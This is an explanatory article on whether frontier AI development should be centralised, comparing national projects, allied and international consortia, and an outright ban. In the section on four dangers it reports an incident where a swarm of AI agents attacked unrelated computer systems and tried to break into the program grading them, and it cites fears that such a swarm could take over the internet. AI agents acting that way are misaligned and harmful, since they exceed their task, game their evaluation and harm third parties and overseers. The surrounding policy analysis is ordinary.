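# Whether to centralise AI development, and how safety arguments shape the policy debate

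## What centralising AI development means, and who develops it now

Centralising AI development means reducing the number of independent organisations that build the most capable AI systems, in the extreme case to one. The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people on all sides expect these companies to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and later superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at almost all such work. They disagree about how many organisations should build these systems, under whose authority, and whether anyone should build them at all. Much of the argument rests on warnings of danger, and some of the most prominent warnings come from the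 companies that the resulting rules would apply to.

### Development, access and regulation

People in this dispute often mix up three questions: who trains frontier models, who may use them, and who sets the rules. The answer to one can change without changing the others. For example, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on the strategic effects of centralisation, describes a design in which a single project would do only the first large stage of training and the safety testing. The project would then have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access, so access would remain broad even though development was fully centralised.

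The reverse case came up in November 2026, when Mills (2026) described, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a debate inside the two companies over whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. The number of developers would stay the same, but everyone outside the companies would lose access to the strongest systems.

Regulating AI development is different from centralising it, since a government can bind companies it does not own, but regulation can still affect how many of those companies survive. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, objects to the rules Anthropic wants, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups cannot. If Sacks is right, a safety rule could centralise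 development even if nobody had proposed centralising it.

Any proposal for "one project" also needs a defined geographic scope. Forethought asks only about Western developers. Merging all of them would leave Chinese developers in place, so most schemes for a single project would in practice leave at least two projects in the world.

### The range of arrangements

The main options differ in who does the training and, more importantly, in who can say yes or no to it.

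| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Who holds the main decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | A single organisation that a government owns or directs | That government and the project's managers |
| One international project | A joint organisation of several states | The member states, under whatever voting rule they agree |
| A few licensed companies | Companies that hold a regulator's permission | Company executives, within limits that the regulator enforces |
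| An unregulated handful of companies | Whichever companies can pay for it | Executives, boards and investors |
| Many developers with open models | Companies, universities and public bodies, with outsiders free to modify what they publish | Each developer for its own models, then every user who downloads them |
| A ban | Nobody, above some level of capability or computing power | The governments that set the level, check compliance and may later lift the ban |

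A country can reach the first arrangement by nationalising existing developers, which means taking ownership or direct control of them, or through a state-backed merger. Forethought suggests a mixed form, in which several companies stay independent but each needs a central body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable system.

As of December 2026, AI development is closest to the scenario in which a handful of developers lead without regulation, with open models some months behind. The leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. There is little binding law, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive had called for them.

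### Developers in December 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on how they are counted. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's annual survey of the field, counts three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A count by compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI, gives five. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the compute each could use at the end of 2025, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. OpenAI could use about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most. All five belong to American companies.

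*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December 2026, on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. OpenAI's current model is GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's models belong to the Gemini series.

The developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and modify, trail these companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these models from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese: Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. Few if any well-known releases are fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen and found that none came with the information about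 training data that the standard definition requires.

Raschka measured an open model's lag by counting the days since a public closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no open model had overtaken it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla gave a longer overall lag of about four months on general capability, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts open models six to seven months behind in hacking, the skill that worries security officials most. Together, these estimates put the lag at roughly two to seven months, and it may be longer for a dangerous skill than for general capability.

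All these figures compare only public models. According to more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased systems far more powerful than their products. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The leading companies' lead over everybody else is therefore larger than any public ranking can show, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

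### Why so few companies compete

Cost is much of what limits who can develop frontier AI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. Growth since then looks somewhat slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that costs rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. At the older rate, they would have risen about eighteenfold. Missing data may explain part of the difference. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, which Poleg used, have no figure for training computation, and many of these are the newest leading models.

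The final training run accounts for only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just three months, July to September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

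A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a newcomer would need about $70 billion of buildings and chips to match it.

A newcomer could rent hardware instead, as the leaders do. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and lease the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its competitor xAI built, and part of a second site. Renting lowers the sum a company must raise at the start, but it also gives a few hardware owners, some of them rivals, a say in who can compete.

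None of this implies that the market will shrink to one developer by itself. Forethought calculates that if building AGI costs each project C and the whole market brings in revenue R, two projects that split the market evenly can both cover their costs as long as R is more than 2C. More generally, n projects can survive while R is more than nC. Rising costs reduce the number of projects the market can support, and rising revenues increase it. Revenues have been rising very fast. Anthropic's went from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The calculation leaves out price wars, which would shrink R as rivals entered, and competition law, which works against monopoly. Even so, it supports the view that scale leads to few developers much more strongly than the view that it leads to one.

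Followers also spend less than leaders. If most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a company that learns this from the leaders can reproduce their results for a fraction of the price. This helps to explain how China's six leading AI firms stay within months of the frontier on about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

AI development could become even more concentrated. The five big developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15 to 20 per cent. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, those two would hold about 80 per cent within five years if they started from 20 per cent and their compute grew a third faster than the world total.

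Compute also matters to this dispute because governments can control it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell or rent chips, officials can count them, and a few firms dominate several steps of their manufacture. A licensing scheme, a ban and a single national project would all rely on these properties. Sastry and colleagues therefore list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through hardware.

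### Four dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. In late 2026, participants in the debate most often cite the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could cause a catastrophe. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. This forecast is his judgement and is not based on a published model.

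Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, especially through cyberattacks and biological weapons. The risk depends at least as much on access to a model as on its development. Access depends on the safeguards around the model, whether anyone can download it, and whether thieves can steal its weights.

The debate includes the risk of war between states because AI could determine the balance of military power. A government that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming lead has a motive to act before that happens. Forethought gives the example of China responding to US centralisation by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

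Concentration of power means a small group holds a growing share of economic, political or military power. In its mild form, most people and firms get worse or later access to powerful AI than its owners do. At the extreme, a small group uses AI to seize permanent control of a state.

An arrangement that reduces one of these dangers can easily increase another. A single project has no domestic rival to race against, but it gives one group control of the technology. Open models spread power widely, including to criminals. The choice therefore depends largely on how likely each danger is. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but its note also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and says that many others put it higher. A reader with a much higher estimate could accept most of the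 analysis and still want a single project, provided that it did slow the race.

### Outline of the debate, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause had made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.
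- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2024: A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute organised a new statement, this time for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it.
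- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI research.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction.
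- 29 September 2026: The leading developers signed the voluntary White House accord.
- 30 November 2026: Three leading developers called for limits within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation while rejecting a halt as infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and defended commercial competition as a safeguard against concentrated power. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

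## The case for a single government-led project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

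Several writers go further and want the US government to take control of frontier AI. Some want this so that the US can beat China and keep a future weapon under military discipline, while others want to take AI away from the billionaires who own it.

### The national security argument

The Commission was worried about China. The Decoder reported in *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* that the Commission judged the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the method to the executive branch. The proposal was therefore less centralised than its name suggests,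 since a government can contract with several competing companies without merging them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for something closer to a merger in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays with a chapter called "The Project". He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the least bad option. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 officials will see superintelligence as the decisive military technology and take charge. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power.

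Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the chain of command. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, the head of a company that owns it could overthrow the government, and AI would have replaced most of the employees who might refuse orders. He concedes that the US armed forces could seize power too, but argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them for a very long time, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. He seems to mean OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

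He also argues that no private company can protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and he thinks this alone almost settles the matter.

The safety argument for a single project is that competition makes it hard for companies to slow down. A developer with a lead of several months could use some of that time for safety research, but a company that does so alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's own safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one list of conditions for stopping and keep to it. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could do the same, because he expects decisions to come too fast for them. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by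 three months because of ambiguous safety results, just as they learn that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

A government can also make agreements that a company cannot. Aschenbrenner wants close allies to pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb. He wants other countries to receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own.

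This is a strong case against leaving several American companies to race each other, if superintelligence is near and will be militarily decisive. The safety argument is weaker when China is taken into account, because a merged project would still have a foreign rival, and Aschenbrenner wants it to win that race as well as to slow down when necessary. How much time the project could spend on safety would depend on how far ahead it was.

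### The argument from democratic control

Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants the state to take over AI companies because he distrusts their owners. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also notes that many people suspect such forecasts are meant to raise the companies' value before they sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the danger is real or the forecasts are promotion, and Ackerman sees that uncertainty as a reason in itself not to leave the owners in charge.

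Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. In a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing. He says the issue is sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few very rich men have the final say over a weapon of mass destruction.

In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a more moderate case for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) sets out their reasoning in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing with it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce both electricity and bombs. They worry that a handful of firms will turn economic power into political power. They also think the public has earned a share of the profits, because it paid for decades of the underlying research and generated the data that the models learn from.

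Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and then pay their staff civil-service salaries. Both companies began by promising to develop AI in humanity's interest, and Schneier and Sanders think market incentives overrode that promise.

Aschenbrenner and Ackerman agree that no private executive should control something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, but they want very different organisations to replace private control. Aschenbrenner wants AI development to become part of the national security state, with vetted staff and secure buildings. Ackerman objects to the AI industry partly because it is already embedding itself in the national security state. Baig and Annett would want the project to pay dividends, which matters little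 to someone who expects a war-like emergency. Nationalising the companies would satisfy both camps at first, but the government could not then run the project in the way each camp wants.

Some on the left reject the idea altogether. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls AI a tool for cheapening labour. On that view, public ownership would not change AI's effect on workers. The same magazine also ran *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argued for more public ownership than politicians had proposed.

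### Forms of state control

The government could own the companies outright and appoint their managers. Altman said in March 2026 that AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. President Trump ruled it out in an interview with TIME that autumn, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Ackerman's version also faces a serious legal obstacle, because the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property.

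**Equity stakes.** Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The president would nominate its members from a list Congress supplies. A 5 per cent dividend would pay each American a little over $1,000 a year. The companies would remain separate, but one body would hold half of each, so it could in principle press them all to slow down together. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

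Trump's version is smaller and vaguer. On 5 June, days after Sanders made a similar argument, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to reports in July, Altman had suggested that each leading company give the government a 5 per cent stake (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's share would have been worth about $42.6 billion. In the autumn interview Trump said only that he "might" do it, and Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

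A 5 per cent holding would give the public some money but very little control. It could even weaken oversight, because a government that profits from a company has a reason to protect it. Blueprint for Free Speech raised this objection in *How public good can trump private profit*. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) described Trump's idea as demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

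The government can also buy influence through contracts. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Even the full $200 million is only about 2 per cent of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in three months, so contracts of this size cannot steer a developer through money alone. Aschenbrenner has much larger contracts in mind, like those that tie Boeing and Lockheed Martin to the Pentagon.

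**Emergency powers.** Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the president can clearly move government orders to the front of a company's queue. The law's text also allows the president to force companies to accept contracts and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but governments have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. Courts may well doubt that it covers a product the company does not make, such as a model retrained without its safeguards.

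None of these powers transfers ownership, so they would not deliver the confiscation Ackerman wants. They might still work as a threat. They were due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended them again.

**Pooling compute.** Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the same law might let a government project claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would centralise development without the state buying shares in the developers, though lawyers disagree about whether it is feasible. Pooling would also make the project stronger. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, three and a half times what OpenAI had. But Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would bring a one-time gain equal to roughly one year's growth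 at that rate. Much of that hardware also serves paying customers, whom the project would have to cut off.

### What a well-built project would need

In her paper, Hastings-Woodhouse examines what would make a government project less dangerous if one existed, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether to centralise.

The central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project. Her main model is the board that oversees US nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, who need Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas Congress would give the AGI board binding authority. Engineers would have to show it evidence of safety at four points:

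- before the main training run
- after that run, before further training
- before staff use the model internally
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

A supermajority would have to approve each step. The board would rule only on technical safety and would have no say over how the government used the finished system.

Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, with the board making the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could appeal anonymously, through a representative, to a panel outside their chain of command. Auditors would check whether managers followed the rules. A separate team would only estimate the risk of catastrophe, because people who want to go ahead may understate the danger.

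The hardest problem is the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to produce a convincing safety case for very advanced models in time, and concludes that pauses are likely. Yet the Commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing". If Congress set up a project to beat China and the board then stopped it for a year, the board would be doing its job but defeating the purpose for which Congress had funded the project. The paper proposes planning for this from the start, with a team that prepares for diplomacy and a national laboratory that develops ways to verify an international agreement.

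Finding board members could be difficult too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She excludes concentration of power from her paper's scope, although it is probably the main worry about giving one project this much authority.

### How well the Manhattan Project comparison fits

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading about cost. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money, while a single one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion. Private investors are already paying for frontier AI, whereas only a government would pay for an atomic bomb in the 1940s. The argument for state money becomes stronger if the cost reaches trillions of dollars, as Aschenbrenner expects.

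**Secrecy** would be harder as well. The vice president and most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, but large data centres are easy to detect, and the companies' researchers and customers would notice a merger. Khanna adds that guards can fence off a reactor but not code that is already on millions of laptops. That is true of open-weight models, but the weights of the newest closed models and the methods behind them are still secret, and a government could try to keep them so. Aschenbrenner does not want to copy the wartime secrecy in any case, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

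The Manhattan Project's known goal was to build a bomb, and a test explosion would show whether it had succeeded. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans "across all cognitive domains", and no single test could show that a system had met that definition. Reaching AGI also would not finish the work, since the project would still have to keep the system under control and decide what to do with it.

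The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project is that private companies already build AI. No company was selling atomic bombs in 1942, so the government did not have to take a business away from anyone. The wartime production of tanks and aircraft may be a better precedent. An article in the Hamiltonian Journal on the race to AGI points out that President Roosevelt formed a partnership with the owners of Detroit's factories instead of nationalising them. Aschenbrenner uses the similar example of Boeing, which built the B-29 bomber with the military, at a higher cost than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned to build airliners.

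*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The analogy does fit badly on these four points, but that is mainly a reason not to copy the Manhattan Project's design. Aschenbrenner's arguments about command and security do not depend on the analogy.

### Bureaucracy and lost innovation

Critics say government control would make AI worse. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer warns of bureaucracy, favouritism and lost innovation. Khanna argues that officials reward caution and accountability, while breakthroughs come from rapid trial and error. He thinks a nationalised laboratory's AI might well be safer, but would very likely be slower and less capable.

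The Manhattan Project gives this objection some support. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full programme did not begin until December 1941. In the meantime, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was possible. A two-year delay would ruin a project's chances in a race where the best open-weight models are only months behind. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he argues that the government will step in eventually, so it should start early enough to learn.

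The objection's importance depends on the project's goal. Someone who wants to beat China should take it very seriously. For someone who mainly fears loss of control, slower progress is part of the project's appeal, provided foreign developers slow down too. Ackerman and Sanders can also accept some delay, and Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down.

The form of control matters just as much. Civil-service pay could drive away highly paid researchers, but a project that works through contracts could leave the companies' pay and managers in place. The government could also own frontier models without owning the thousands of firms that build products on them. Khanna thinks competition matters most among those firms, and that the case for nationalisation is strongest for the frontier models.

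A merger would remove competition between the frontier developers, each of which can now try an idea that the others have rejected. The Manhattan Project dealt with this problem by pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams for different approaches to safety. Parallel teams would recover some of the variety, but they would still share one budget and one leadership. If that leadership turned down a researcher's idea, the researcher would have no other American frontier developer to take it to.

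## The case for an international project or an international ban

A single American project would leave one government in control of frontier AI, and other countries would have to trust it not to use that AI against them. Some writers therefore think only a body of several governments could safely hold a monopoly. Others think nobody should hold one and want states to agree to ban superintelligence. The two positions overlap because an international monopoly would need something close to a ban on everyone else's frontier training.

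### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the most far-reaching reason for sharing control. If developers learn to make AGI reliably follow the principles they give it, the first project to build AGI must choose those principles, and by default its governing board would have the last word. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly (an intelligence explosion), the board would control a technology that nobody else could match. It might be able to raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. The board would give up this power only if it chose to. The project would have become a de facto world government, perhaps without anyone intending it.

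Any of these steps could fail. Bottlenecks might slow progress, or competitors might catch up within months. Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but admits that nobody knows how fast or concentrated it would be.

A private company is the kind of organisation least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and seize it. A group of governments is the most likely to, because it would start with more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential enemies. An international project could therefore make a world government more likely, but no single leader would control the result.

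Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that representing a hundred million people instead of one ruler is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion people adds only about one or two more. That may be a fair way to count diversity of moral views, but it is a poor measure of consent, because the billions of people outside the coalition would bear the same risks without a vote.

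### MAGIC, a CERN for AI and an allied partnership

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud providers to refuse larger training runs and would check each other's enforcement. They would also keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out or cheated.

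The suggested limit under MAGIC was 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times that limit. The rule would therefore have stopped companies from repeating a training run that OpenAI had already finished.

MAGIC's researchers would first try to match the capabilities of existing systems using designs they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, because these cost almost nothing to share with every member. The facility would have no internet connection and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal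 and adds that MAGIC would also work to prevent illegal development elsewhere.

Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join, but they see that this conflicts with security, because research on safer designs could leak and make dangerous models stronger. Their compromise is that many countries would observe the moratorium while only a few took part in the most sensitive work. They set aside the question of whether the plan is politically feasible, and they give no voting rule. The missing rule is a serious gap in a plan for the world's only AGI developer, because governments would argue most about who could approve its next step.

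People often call an international laboratory of this kind a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. The comparison explains why states might pool their money. According to Belfield, particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so governments built them together. They also approved each new machine separately, which let them increase spending gradually. But the name covers several plans, including a general AI laboratory, one for safety research only and one for frontier training. CERN's physics also has few military uses, so rival powers can work there together. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage makes a joint US-China project for frontier AI neither feasible nor desirable.

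He proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies, and compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The partnership would start with a pilot training run and expand if that went well. No law would forbid private frontier training. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which would pass them on to licensed companies when the next generation arrived.

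Belfield considers giving allies votes, but expects the United States would reject any rule that risked deadlock or let others outvote it. Allies would more likely be notified and consulted, and could leave if they objected. He ranks the partnership above private and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and some depend on allies being able to restrain the United States. That would be hard if the computers were on American soil, American agencies guarded them and the US government made the decisions.

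### Forethought's Intelsat model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving other countries actual votes. Its model is Intelsat, the consortium that a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins the treaty | The US, democratic allies and companies | Nine founding countries, then other countries and large companies that buy in |
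| Who decides | Not specified | The US government, after consulting allies | Member countries, with votes in proportion to equity |
| Who benefits | All member states | All partners, with the US first in line | Shareholders, with some equity reserved for cooperative countries |
| How it keeps others out | A compute cap and export controls | Control over who gets the newest chips | A compute cap and exclusion from AI trade |

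Under Forethought's plan, a few democracies would first form a coalition to gain leverage, then negotiate with the United States. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chipmaking. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, so that China is more likely to join later.

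The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which principles the AI follows, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

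The other founders' agreement could be the only check on the United States, which might pass the two-thirds test by itself. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but could not vote with them. Countries would hold the other 77 per cent, so the American 52 per cent would carry 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. The same would be true at the start, before companies had bought any shares. This assumes that the rules would not count unsold and non-voting shares in the total.

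The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the founders' agreement and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Amendments count as major decisions, so the United States might be able to rewrite the whole treaty alone. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it shows how much of the protection for other countries depends on one clause.

The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but the project would gain a long enough lead that it could slow down or stop for a few months when it mattered most. A member that wanted to train its own model above 10^27 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would check that the model could not automate much AI research.

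Two physical safeguards would protect the other founders if the United States tried to take over. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country could trigger kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them required at least six founders. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a random polynomial curve of degree five and gives each founder one point on it. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it. This protects stored weights well, but the project has to decrypt them to run the model, and the host of the data centre might be able to copy them then.

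Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated version of the same proposal, concedes that the United States might reject foreign kill switches. An alternative would let each founder own a share of the chips and destroy only that share.

Countries in good standing would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All others would lose AI-related trade. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

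It is less clear why the United States would sign. Forethought lists shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips as benefits. It adds that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, and that the threat need not be very credible because the deal requires so little of the United States. But such a deal would also do little to restrain the United States, which works against the proposal's main purpose.

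Forethought thinks such a deal is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but doubts that they will. The author has also become more hesitant about the proposal since first writing it, and now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion would be muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI safe.

### The case for prohibition

All of these projects would eventually try to build AGI or something stronger, and supporters of prohibition object to that goal. They argue that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, better voting rules will not make it safe, and even a careful international laboratory could lose control of it.

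The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a more detailed draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs, tracked AI chips, and banned research that moved towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI that was safe. According to the draft, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

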